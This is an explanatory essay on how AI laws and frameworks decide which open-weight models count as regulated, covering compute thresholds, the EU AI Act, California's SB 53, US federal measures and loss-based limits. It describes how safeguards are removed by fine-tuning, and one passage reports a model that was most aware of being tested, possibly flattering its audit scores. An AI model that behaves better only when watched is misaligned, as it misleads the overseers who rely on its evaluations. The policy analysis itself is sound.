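# When an open-weight AI model should count as a regulated or dangerous model

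## Open-weight release and the scope of a rule

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer has published its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download them, run the model on their own machines and alter it, and nobody can recall the copies. Several AI laws and company safety frameworks impose duties only on models that pass some test of power or danger. Such a test is hard to write even for a model that stays on its developer's servers, and open release makes it harder.

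The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that, as of December 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the best public closed models by about three months. An ability that a closed developer restricts with filters and account checks may therefore soon appear in an open-weight model that has neither.

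### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

Training a model means repeatedly adjusting its weights until its outputs fit the training data. For a leading model, this costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored as files, and anyone who has those files can use the model without paying to train it. For this reason, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, identify the weights, rather than the code or the data, as the component that matters most for governance.

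The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets people use the model only through its own service, such as a chat application or an API that other people's software can send requests to. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, as Meta did with Llama 4 and the Chinese company DeepSeek did with R1.

People often call such releases "open source", but for most of them the name is wrong. Open-source software comes with its source code and a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it. An open-source model would also include its training code and an account of its training data, which outsiders need to rebuild it from scratch. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from Mozilla, which campaigns for openness, covers sixteen notable open releases. None came with the data recipe required by the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition.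 Some licences also restrict use, but they do little to stop someone who already has the files. Özcan and colleagues point to the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence expressly forbade. For a regulator worried about misuse, then, the important distinction is whether the weights are published, because keeping the training data secret does not make a model harder to copy.

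Fine-tuning changes a finished model's behaviour by training it further on a smaller set of data. It costs much less than the original training. A law firm can fine-tune a model to draft contracts, and speakers of a minority language can adapt one that handles their language badly. Some closed developers sell fine-tuning through an API, but they still hold the weights and can refuse a request.

Developers can train safeguards against harmful use into a model's weights, so that it refuses to help with a weapon, for example. They can also run safeguards around the model, with filters that screen requests and answers and staff who look for abuse. Anyone who has downloaded the weights can leave the filters out. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) call this step trivial in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. Trained refusals are harder to remove, but fine-tuning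 can do it, and people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models for that purpose. People who fine-tune a model on harmless data also sometimes weaken its refusals without noticing.

### What changes when the weights are public

In April 2025, outside testers found that an update of GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's main closed models, flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version. Casper and colleagues compare this episode with the case of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released a few months later. Users were downloading it more than three million times a month from the hosting site Hugging Face. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but every existing copy would have kept working as before.

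Releasing the weights also removes other controls. A company that hosts its model can check who its customers are, watch for patterns of abuse, close accounts and quickly install a fix for everyone. Once people run the model on their own hardware, the developer cannot see how they use it, has no accounts to close and must hope that they install its fixes. It also cannot rely on labels that mark text or images as AI-made, since users can remove them. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes release as one-directional, because a developer can open a closed model at any time but can never close an open one. Hosting sites can take a model down, which deters casual misusers, but determined ones will find another copy.

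How much harm follows depends on the model. Altered open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. Running and fine-tuning the largest text models takes serious computing power and skill, so Tse and colleagues expect the risk there to lie mainly with well-resourced groups. But they add that one such group can strip the safeguards and post the result, which ordinary users can then obtain without any skill. Özcan and colleagues had seen no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models when they wrote in mid-2025, but they warned against taking that as evidence of safety, since the models were improving quickly.

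Most people who download a model mean no harm, and they can do things with it that a hosted service does not allow. Some research on how models work inside requires the weights, which an API does not expose. The release of R1 let academics do independent safety research on a model close to the best available at the time. Auditors can check a developer's claims against what the model does. Security testers can attack the model with the same tools a criminal would use, which gives more realistic results than sending prompts to a service. Flaws are also more likely to be found when more people examine a model, although Bengio and colleagues note that this is not guaranteed.

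Much of the appeal of open-weight models is that people can run them locally. A hospital can keep patient records on its own premises while a model summarises them. A security team can study vulnerabilities without relying on an outside supplier. In the introduction to the Mozilla study, Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's technology chief, describes farmers in East Africa who point a phone at a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis with no signal, from a model small enough to run on the phone. He also describes a broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with hardly any commercial market. Groups like these could never pay to train a leading model, and a company that served them through an API could change its prices or withdraw. Open weights also let small firms enter a market that a few rich companies would otherwise have to themselves.

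The economic value of all this is uncertain. Open models are widely used. In a 2026 survey by Mozilla and the research firm SlashData, 79% of developers used open models, 71% used closed ones and half used both, though the open models reached finished products less often. But Özcan and colleagues found few studies of the economic effect of open-weight models in particular, so they relied on an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2% to national incomes in the long run. That estimate is only suggestive, because open-source software and open-weight models differ in the ways described above.

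Bengio and colleagues think that the benefits of releasing a model's weights may outweigh the added risk if the model is too weak to be dangerous. Few people would want a regulator to inspect a cassava classifier, for example, but someone has to decide which models need inspection.

### How a scope rule works

A scope rule is the part of a law or framework that determines which models or developers its duties apply to. *Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) divides scope into what a law regulates, whom it binds, where it applies and when.

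Lawmakers usually decide which models a rule covers by setting a threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) defines a threshold as a comparison between some quantity and a fixed value, where those above the value face closer scrutiny than those below. The EU's AI Act, for example, by default uses training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and sets the value at 10²⁵ operations. Developers of models above that value must report serious incidents, maintain cybersecurity, and test the models, including by attacking them. A law could also forbid release until the tests are done.

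Thresholds are common outside AI. American law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million and subjects banks with at least $250 billion in assets to heavier supervision. The lead limit applies to the harmful substance itself, while the bank rule uses size as a proxy for the damage a failure would do. AI rules could use either kind of threshold. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* groups the candidates by whether they measure the developer (number of employees), the cost (training compute), the model (score on a test of finding software flaws) or the impact (number of commercial users).

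These quantities become known at different times, and the timing is critical for open weights. A developer can estimate training compute before training begins, but test results exist only once there is a model to test, and user numbers only after release. A company that hosts its model can still act on late information by adding a filter or withdrawing the model. If user numbers trigger the duties for an open-weight model, any duty to test before release or to delay it takes effect only after the files are public. The developer also could not count the users reliably.

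If a law covers only models with dangerous capabilities, someone must assess a model for danger to learn whether the law requires an assessment. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), an early proposal for rules on the most advanced models, acknowledged this problem. Some of its authors preferred to cover any attempt to push past the existing frontier, for instance by using more training compute than any system already in use. That rule is easier to apply, but it also covers some harmless models.

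Schuett offers a checklist for judging such compromises. A legal definition should cover neither too many cases nor too few. People should be able to understand it and to determine clearly and easily, from information they normally have, whether it covers a given case. It should also still work as technology changes. A definition that meets all these criteria for hosted services can fail most of them for published weights.

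### A definition that fails on publication

Suppose a law covers "any AI service that, as offered to the public, can guide a beginner through an attack on a bank's network". The operator of such a service must test it every three months, report misuse within three days and suspend the service if it fails a test. An imaginary company, Alder, hosts a model capable of giving such guidance, but the model refuses these requests and a filter blocks any harmful answers it still produces. The law does not apply to Alder's service because a beginner cannot get the guidance from it.

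Alder then publishes the weights. It may no longer be offering a service, in which case the law no longer covers it. If a download counts as a service, the model "as offered" still refuses. A stranger in another country then fine-tunes the refusals away and posts the altered copy. It is unclear whether the law now covers Alder's model or only the stranger's, and who the "operator" is when a student runs that copy on a laptop. Alder cannot see how people use the copies, so it cannot report misuse, and it cannot suspend files it does not hold. It may also object that a rival's model, free to download since the spring, could already do the same things.

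Tse and colleagues ran into the same problem when they adapted an existing risk framework to open-weight models. They found that many of its procedures depended on the developer being able to restrict access, monitor use or roll back a release.

A drafter repairing the imaginary law would have to choose what to measure. The existing text uses a capability threshold, so the rule applies to models above a set level of ability at a harmful task. That ability is closely related to the harm but expensive to test. Training compute is easier to count but only loosely related to attacks on banks. The drafter would also have to decide whether publishing the weights should itself bring extra duties or, as some argue, an exemption.

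Whatever the measure, the result depends on which version of the model is tested. Alder's model falls outside the law as downloaded, with its refusals intact, but falls inside it once a competent adversary has fine-tuned it. Tse and colleagues would judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced user could get out of the weights. This approach measures the real danger more closely, but the test is harder to specify and repeat.

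Alder's complaint about its rival raises the question of which baseline a law should use. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds beyond what existing models and other sources already allow, and a law that counted only marginal risk might not apply to Alder. But Bengio and colleagues warn that if each new release adds a little risk and each developer uses the previous release as its baseline, the total risk can grow large without any single model crossing the threshold.

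The rule must also specify who has to comply. The stranger's altered copy is a derivative, a model made by modifying a released one. The duties could stay with Alder, pass to the stranger, or fall on the site that hosts the copy or the business that runs it. No one but Alder could have tested the model before its release, while taking down the hosted copy is up to the site. The stranger did the damage but may live outside the law's jurisdiction.

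## Training compute, company size and other stand-ins for danger

Lawmakers have mostly decided which models a law covers by using figures that a developer already knows, above all training compute and annual revenue, so that developers don't have to test a model for danger just to learn whether the law applies. Neither figure measures danger, but lawmakers reason that the models trained with the most compute tend to be the most capable, that the most capable models are the most likely to be dangerous, and that large companies can best afford the paperwork.

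The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain why the Commission chose to use training compute. It could not list every ability that a general-purpose model must have, and it wanted conditions simple enough for many companies to check. Training compute combines the size of a model and the amount of its training data in one number, which developers can estimate fairly easily. The guidelines call it "an imperfect proxy" and leave room to use benchmark scores later.

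### The European thresholds

The EU's rules set two compute thresholds. The lower one helps decide whether a model is general-purpose. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, but it gives no compute figure, so the Commission set one. A model normally qualifies if its training used more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. That is roughly the compute needed to train a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed a lower figure, but raised it after deciding that the smallest models among its examples, which came from academic groups and research non-profits, were not typical of the models the Act should cover.

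The lower figure is only indicative. A system that only transcribes speech does not count as general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and an unusually versatile model can count even if its training took fewer operations than the lower figure. Developers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, though some open-source models are exempt from some of these requirements.

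The higher figure, 10²⁵ operations, concerns systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable general-purpose models. The legal criterion is whether a model's abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations meets this criterion, so the Commission does not have to prove it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold.

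According to the European Commission's public guidance, a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at the latest, once a model's training compute crosses 10²⁵ operations or the developer learns that it will. The notice can therefore be due during training, before any weights are public.

The developer can use the notice to contest the presumption by arguing that the model is less capable than the leading ones despite the compute used to train it, or that it poses no systemic risk for some other reason. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it informs the developer. Otherwise, they apply from the moment the model reached the compute threshold. A company that published the weights before the Commission rejected its argument would have released a regulated model without doing what the law required, and it could not recall the weights.

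Under the Act, the Commission must adjust the compute threshold when technological changes, such as better algorithms or more efficient hardware, make that necessary, and it can do so without a new law. The Digital Omnibus, the Commission proposal that led to the 2026 amendments to the Act, dealt mainly with delaying the rules for high-risk systems and did not change the threshold or the notification procedure.

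### The American state thresholds

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the laws that three American states have passed on the most advanced models. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect in January 2027. All three laws require developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The laws also use the same two thresholds, 10²⁶ operations of training compute and $500 million of annual revenue.

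California's statute defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Anyone who has trained or started to train such a model is a frontier developer. If a frontier developer and its affiliates together had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, the developer is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risk.

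The revenue test can only narrow the group selected by the compute test. A company with $50 billion in revenue falls outside the law if none of its models took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Revenue is also a poor guide to the reach of an open-weight model, because a company that gives its model away earns nothing from the downloads.

California's thresholds are more rigid than Europe's. A developer above them cannot avoid coverage by arguing that its model is harmless, and the state cannot designate a worrying model that falls below them. From 2027 the state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can adopt them. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, counts which companies to cover among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even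 stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) contains recommendations that point towards a wider scope, with state baseline standards for all AI companies.

### Working out a model's training compute

A simple formula gives a good estimate of the compute used in the main training run:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that make up the weights. Tokens are the words and word fragments that developers split the training text into. Predicting one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more operations, for a total of about six per parameter for each token.

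Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵

That is almost four times the EU's line for systemic risk and a little over a third of the line in the state laws.

Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released a year later, has about a trillion parameters in total. Its network contains many separate blocks, called experts, and it sends each token through only a few of them. About 32 billion parameters are therefore active for any one token. The rest do no arithmetic on that token, so the formula leaves them out. With 15.5 trillion training tokens, the sum is:

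6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.55 × 10¹³) ≈ 3 × 10²⁴

Kimi K2 falls below both compute thresholds. Mistakenly using its trillion total parameters in the calculation would give about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, well above the European threshold.

Kimi K2 did better than the other model on most tests of coding and reasoning, though it was trained with about one-thirteenth of the compute. A regulator who examined only models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations would have examined the weaker model and missed the stronger one. Newer models have long since overtaken both.

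### How compute and capability come apart

Distillation, which trains one model (the student) on the outputs of another (the teacher), is one of the least compute-intensive ways to get a capable model under a threshold. The student gains much of the teacher's ability without repeating its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek published several small models that it had made by fine-tuning open-weight models from Alibaba and Meta on about 800,000 examples produced with its R1 model. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter student on a billion tokens of a teacher's answers adds about 2 × 10²⁰ operations, one fifty-thousandth of the EU's threshold, to the compute already used to train the student.

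Under the AI Act, the compute spent on generating artificial training data counts towards the student's total. But this includes only the compute used to run the teacher, which is a tiny fraction of what was used to train it. An earlier version of New York's law, which the legislature passed in June 2025, went further by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute. The example above would cost far less. Open weights make distillation easier still, because developers can run the teacher themselves, without a company that could notice a flood of suspicious requests.

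Even without a teacher, developers need less compute each year to reach the same ability, because their training methods, data and software improve. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, calls this a gain in software efficiency and estimates it by separating the effect of better methods from that of more compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, an ability that first took 10²⁶ operations would take about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. After roughly fifteen months, the compute needed would fall below the EU's fixed threshold, which would then miss a model as dangerous as the original.

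Developers have also moved some computation from training to use, where a training-compute threshold does not count it. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) uses this shift to argue against compute thresholds. It recounts that California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an earlier bill with a 10²⁶ threshold, in September 2024. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers. It outperformed other leading models in mathematics and coding, and it improved further when it had more time to think. A few months later the smaller o3-mini matched it in those subjects, although Ball and Ramakrishnan think it unlikely that o3-mini's training reached 10²⁶ operations. The developer of an open-weight model cannot limit thinking time, because users decide how long to let the model run.

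How to total a model's training compute is open to dispute. If a training run crashes and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, the repeated work might count once or twice. If a developer uses one model to find a more efficient design for the next, some of the first model's compute might count toward the second's total. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that lawmakers could answer such questions, but they expect different states to answer them differently, and companies to choose whichever method keeps them under the threshold. Existing laws already differ in their wording. The AI Act expressly counts the generation of artificial data, while California's definition mentions fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but not artificial data.

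Outsiders often lack the figures to check any of this. In March 2025, after the researcher Ethan Mollick published an article on the newest models, Anthropic contacted him to say that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (Willison, 2025). Publishing a model's weights lets anyone count its parameters but doesn't show how many tokens the developer trained it on. A model with 32 billion active parameters would cross the EU's compute threshold at about 52 trillion tokens, and a regulator would need the developer's records to know whether it had.

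### Frontier models below the state threshold

Anthropic's disclosures in December 2026 showed that the link between compute and capability had become weak. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, said in a post that many had used far fewer, as reported by the Chinese technology site 机器之心 in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The totals include the later stages of training, according to a post by backslashN on the forum LessWrong, in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Vladimir Nesov replied there that "most" leaves room for the largest Claude models to have used more.

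This matters for the state laws because their duties depend on the particular model as well as the company. Under SB 53, a frontier developer must publish a report on each new frontier model. If Anthropic has trained even one model with more than 10²⁶ operations, it remains a frontier developer, but it does not have to publish a report for a capable model below that threshold. A company whose models all stay below the threshold is not a frontier developer, however good those models are. An open-weight developer that matched Anthropic's efficiency could release a model close to the frontier without having any duties under these laws. Kaplan thinks a company may in future be able to stay at the frontier without ever exceeding 10²⁶ operations in a single training run.

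One response is to lower the threshold. Since June 2026 Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10²⁵ operations for large developers, as 机器之心 notes. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would raise costs for smaller developers and help their richer rivals. In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks puts the leading models at roughly 10²⁷ operations, a hundred times the proposed threshold. Anthropic's disclosure four days later undercut that comparison, at least for most of its own models. The worry about small companies is still fair, and a revenue test would address it for hosted services. Such a test would work less well for open weights, since a small company's model can spread as widely as a large one's. The lower threshold also would not have covered Kimi K2, which used a third as many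 operations.

### Rules that follow the company

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large AI developers as organisations, instead of using a property of the model as the trigger. The law could cover, for example, every developer whose annual spending on AI research or compute exceeds a set amount. American law already treats banks and insurers this way, because their risky products change faster than legislators can describe them.

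The approach avoids most of the counting problems because a company that spends billions on AI research is covered whether its best model came from a huge training run, reinforcement learning or distillation. Regulators could also address risks that aren't tied to a single model, such as the theft of research secrets or sabotage by an employee. Few companies would be covered, since Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that five to ten American firms produce frontier systems, each at a cost of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars.

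The case for a spending threshold is strongest when the companies that spend the most are also the only ones that can give people access to a dangerous model. Open release makes this less likely, because a small firm can distil a large open-weight model and publish the result without coming near the threshold. Several of the best open-weight models also come from Chinese companies, some of them privately held, and an American regulator has no easy way to check what they spend or to make them comply. Compliance would be a problem under a compute rule too, but the regulator could at least estimate compute from a technical report if the developer has published one.

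Ball and Ramakrishnan do not want rules about companies to replace all others, and their paper concerns the most advanced systems, not every harmful one. A rule triggered by company spending would probably cover the first developer to reach a new dangerous ability. It is much less likely to cover a company that releases an open-weight model with the same ability a year later, after the cost has fallen.

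### Perplexity as a replacement for compute

Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote in 2025 that, among the properties of a model, nobody had found a better proxy for danger than training compute. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested a possible alternative in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, where he proposed that developers compare their models by how well they predict text.

During pretraining, the first and usually longest stage, a model learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Researchers score it on text it has not seen by recording the probability *p* it assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of −ln *p*, and perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss, so better models score lower on both. If a model always gives the right token a probability of one quarter, its loss is about 1.39 and its perplexity is 4, as though it were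 guessing among four equally likely options.

As Kaplan summarises the proposal, companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. Each would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a set milestone. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that eight days after Pachocki's article, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called on AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step up. Pachocki wrote about how companies might pace their own progress, but a legislature could use the same kind of limit to decide which models a law should cover.

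Perplexity has a clear advantage over compute because it improves when a developer finds a more efficient way to train. It also summarizes broad ability in one figure and can be measured before the later stages of training begin. If a developer releases the pretrained weights, anyone can measure the model's perplexity on new text without the developer's records. However, some developers publish only the finished model, and the later training changes how it predicts ordinary text.

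Kaplan welcomed the publication of OpenAI's figures and released Anthropic's in return. He called loss an excellent research tool and thinks it reflects ability much better than total compute does, but he argued against basing a limit on it. His main objection is that loss ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns by trial and reward to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. The figures for OpenAI's models that 机器之心 reports from his article clearly show the gap between loss and capability. The capability score comes from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks.

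| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but not the much stronger o3. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads the same data as showing that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, came almost entirely from training after pretraining. Pretraining has since begun to improve quickly again, so loss might track progress better in some years than in others.

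A legal limit based on loss would also give companies a reason to raise their models' loss. Kaplan lists ways to do this that would hardly affect the finished product, such as changing how the learning rate falls at the end of pretraining or adding a second training objective. Customers don't choose models for their low loss, so a company would lose almost nothing by raising it. A company that wanted a lower score on a broad set of benchmarks would have to sell a worse model or lie about it, and an auditor could catch that lie more easily than a deliberately raised loss.

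Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning, which may be less safe. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, the larger ones misbehaved less, with scores falling from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Claude Fable 5.2. This evidence is thin, and Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which could account for some of its good behaviour.

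Loss is also hard to compare between companies because, as Mowshowitz notes, developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data. A regulator would need a common text and a common way of counting, and would have to keep the text secret so that nobody could train on it. Kaplan prefers to keep loss as an early warning and add measures taken after training, including a broad capability index. Anyone could run the benchmarks behind such an index on a published model, and this would cost far less than testing whether the model helps someone build a weapon. But the scores would be available only at the end of development, so the law would have to require them before the weights were released.

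### Compute as a first filter

Few defenders of compute thresholds treat them as a measure of danger. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that regulators should use them as an initial filter to find models that deserve a closer look, and should not decide which safeguards a developer needs on compute alone. Compute suits that job because it is known early and because a new model with an enormous training run is more likely than most to have abilities that nobody has seen before. Distillation and efficiency gains help followers more than leaders, so the filter works best on the first models to reach a new level. Ball and Ramakrishnan don't object to proxies in law, but they argue that compute is becoming a worse one.

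Whether a threshold is good enough depends on what happens to the models it misclassifies. Under the EU's rules, the developer of a harmless model above the threshold must notify the Commission and can argue for an exemption. A dangerous model below the threshold is missed unless officials identify and designate it. For an open-weight model, that decision may come too late, after the weights are published. This is a reason to set a lower threshold for models whose developers plan to publish the weights, or to run a quick capability test on those that fall below it.

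## Whether open release should exempt a model, count against it or make no difference

Lawmakers could count openness against a model by setting a lower threshold for developers who plan to publish their weights, but existing rules seldom do. The EU exempts some open models from paperwork, the White House reportedly left open models out of its testing scheme, and the American state laws treat a public download like any other release. Lawmakers who value openness for its transparency tend to treat open models more leniently, while those who worry that nobody can recall a published model prefer to act earlier.

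### The European exemption

The AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source general-purpose models from three duties: keeping technical documentation for regulators, preparing documentation for companies that build products on the model, and, if they are based outside the EU, appointing a representative there. They must still adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. According to the Act's preamble, the exemptions exist because open models support research and innovation, and because publishing a model already reveals much of what the documentation would. The other two duties remain, it says, because publishing a model reveals little about the training data or whether the developer respected copyright.

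To qualify for the exemption, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, under a licence that lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute the model. The Commission interprets the licence requirement strictly in its guidelines. A licence may require users to credit the developer or to share altered versions on the same terms, and it may include narrow, proportionate restrictions on uses that would endanger public safety, security or fundamental rights. It may not charge a fee, forbid redistribution or limit the model to research. It also may not make large users ask for permission, as Meta's Llama licences do for companies with more than 700 million monthly users. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2 is harder to classify because its credit requirement depends on size. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or $20 million in monthly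 revenue, must display the model's name.

None of these conditions measures danger. Developers of two equally capable models that are equally easy to download can have different duties because one licence contains a commercial clause. That is tolerable while the only duties affected are to provide documentation and appoint a representative. Licence terms would be a bad way to decide which models need safety tests, because a permissive licence does not make a dangerous model safer.

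The Act avoids that mistake by ending the exemption once a model has systemic risk. The developer must then provide the full documentation and meet the Act's extra safety duties. According to the preamble, openness alone does not justify an exemption from these duties, and early notice is especially valuable for models that developers plan to release openly, because compliance may be harder to secure after release.

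The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025, sets out the details for those models. Developers can sign it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories promise to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish or securely delete them. The Code also drops this commitment for any model if the weights of a more capable one are publicly available, so one company's release can relax the security duties on its rivals' closed models. The reasoning is that a thief would gain nothing by stealing a model when a better one is free. This holds only if the comparison covers the abilities that matter, because a model that is weaker overall might still be better at virology.

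Another provision makes openness count against a model in practice. Signatories must choose safety measures that withstand adversarial pressure, including fine-tuning, and must take their release plans into account. A filter may satisfy that commitment for a hosted service, but the developer of an open-weight model needs a different safeguard or must conclude that it should not release the weights.

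### Two American exemptions

In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule that required a licence to export the weights of the most compute-intensive closed models. It exempted published weights and any closed model weaker than the best published one. American export law has long excluded published information, and officials judged that the benefits of open weights outweighed the risks for the time being. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

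Export licensing depends on checking who receives something, and a public file has no list of recipients. A licence to publish would have been a different kind of rule, and would probably have been challenged on free-speech grounds, as controls on encryption code were in the 1990s. But the exemption had the awkward result that a company that needed permission to send its weights to one customer abroad could lawfully have released them to everyone in the world without it.

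Federal policy then moved further in favour of openness. The administration's AI plan of July 2025 called for developers to make open-weight models freely available to download and modify, as reported in Reuters' *White House unveils artificial intelligence policy plan* (2025). Concern about AI-assisted hacking later led to Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directs several agencies to build a classified process for measuring how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) then decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

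Developers of covered models can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the models to other trusted partners. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, so that hospitals or utilities, for example, can use the models to find and fix their own weaknesses first. The scheme is voluntary, and the order says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of a model. The order does not distinguish between open and closed weights.

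Officials made that distinction in the order's implementing framework, which they showed to companies on 4 August without publishing it. According to anonymous sources in Axios' *Scoop* who were briefed on the meetings, the framework defined a covered model as a closed-source model with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks. It also said that nothing in it should be read as restricting open models after their release. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggested that the administration might want more American open models to compete with Chinese ones.

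The framework excluded open models when officials presented it, but that may have changed. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, reported that officials at the same meetings had said an extension to open-weight models was under consideration. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) relayed a WIRED report that the White House was preparing to include open models once they reached frontier-level capability. In mid-October the framework was still secret, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed the models it covers among the things outsiders did not know. By early December no public text had confirmed the extension, and nobody outside the process can verify whether it happened.

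Later federal measures do not settle the matter. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that six AI companies signed a White House accord in September on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Because the accord concerns how a company runs itself, a developer could follow all of it and still publish a model that the NSA had never tested.

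There is a reasonable case for the original exclusion. If the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months, defenders have had time to work with similar abilities before an open model arrives, and a 30-day review would add little. The argument fails for an open model that reaches the frontier first or comes close to it, and the change reported in August would cover that case. Review matters more for such a model than for a closed one, because the developer can act on the testers' findings only before releasing the weights.

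Exemption can also put open developers at a disadvantage. PYMNTS reports that banks, payment firms and merchants were starting to consider the difference in government review when choosing between AI suppliers. A closed model that has been reviewed may look safer to them than an open model that was never eligible, even if it is no safer. The framework's secrecy makes this worse. More than 25 groups from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, and *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that officials had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of the preview.

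### State laws that ignore how a model is released

California's SB 53 neither exempts open models nor gives their developers extra duties. It defines deploying a model as making it available to someone else for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Customers of a hosted service can use a model, but people who download its weights can do all of these things, so publishing the weights is clearly deployment.

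A frontier developer must publish a transparency report before or at the same time as it deploys a new frontier model. If it is also a large developer, the report must summarise its assessment of catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. If the model is hosted, outsiders can still object after reading a report published on launch day, and the company can respond. If the developer releases the weights with the report, users can still learn from it, but any objections come too late to change the release.

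California's drafters anticipated open release in one place. Large developers must explain how they protect *unreleased* weights from theft or tampering, so that duty ends when they publish the weights. The incident-reporting rules suit open models less well. Developers must report any unauthorised access to a model's weights, or unauthorised modification or removal of them, that results in death or injury. Once the weights are public, nobody needs authorisation to obtain them, so a theft report can no longer serve as a warning that a dangerous model has reached strangers. If someone strips out the safeguards in breach of the licence and a person dies, lawyers could argue about whether the modification was "unauthorised". A permissive licence would rule out that argument. The developer would still have to report harm from a catastrophic risk, but it may have to rely on news reports to learn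 of the harm.

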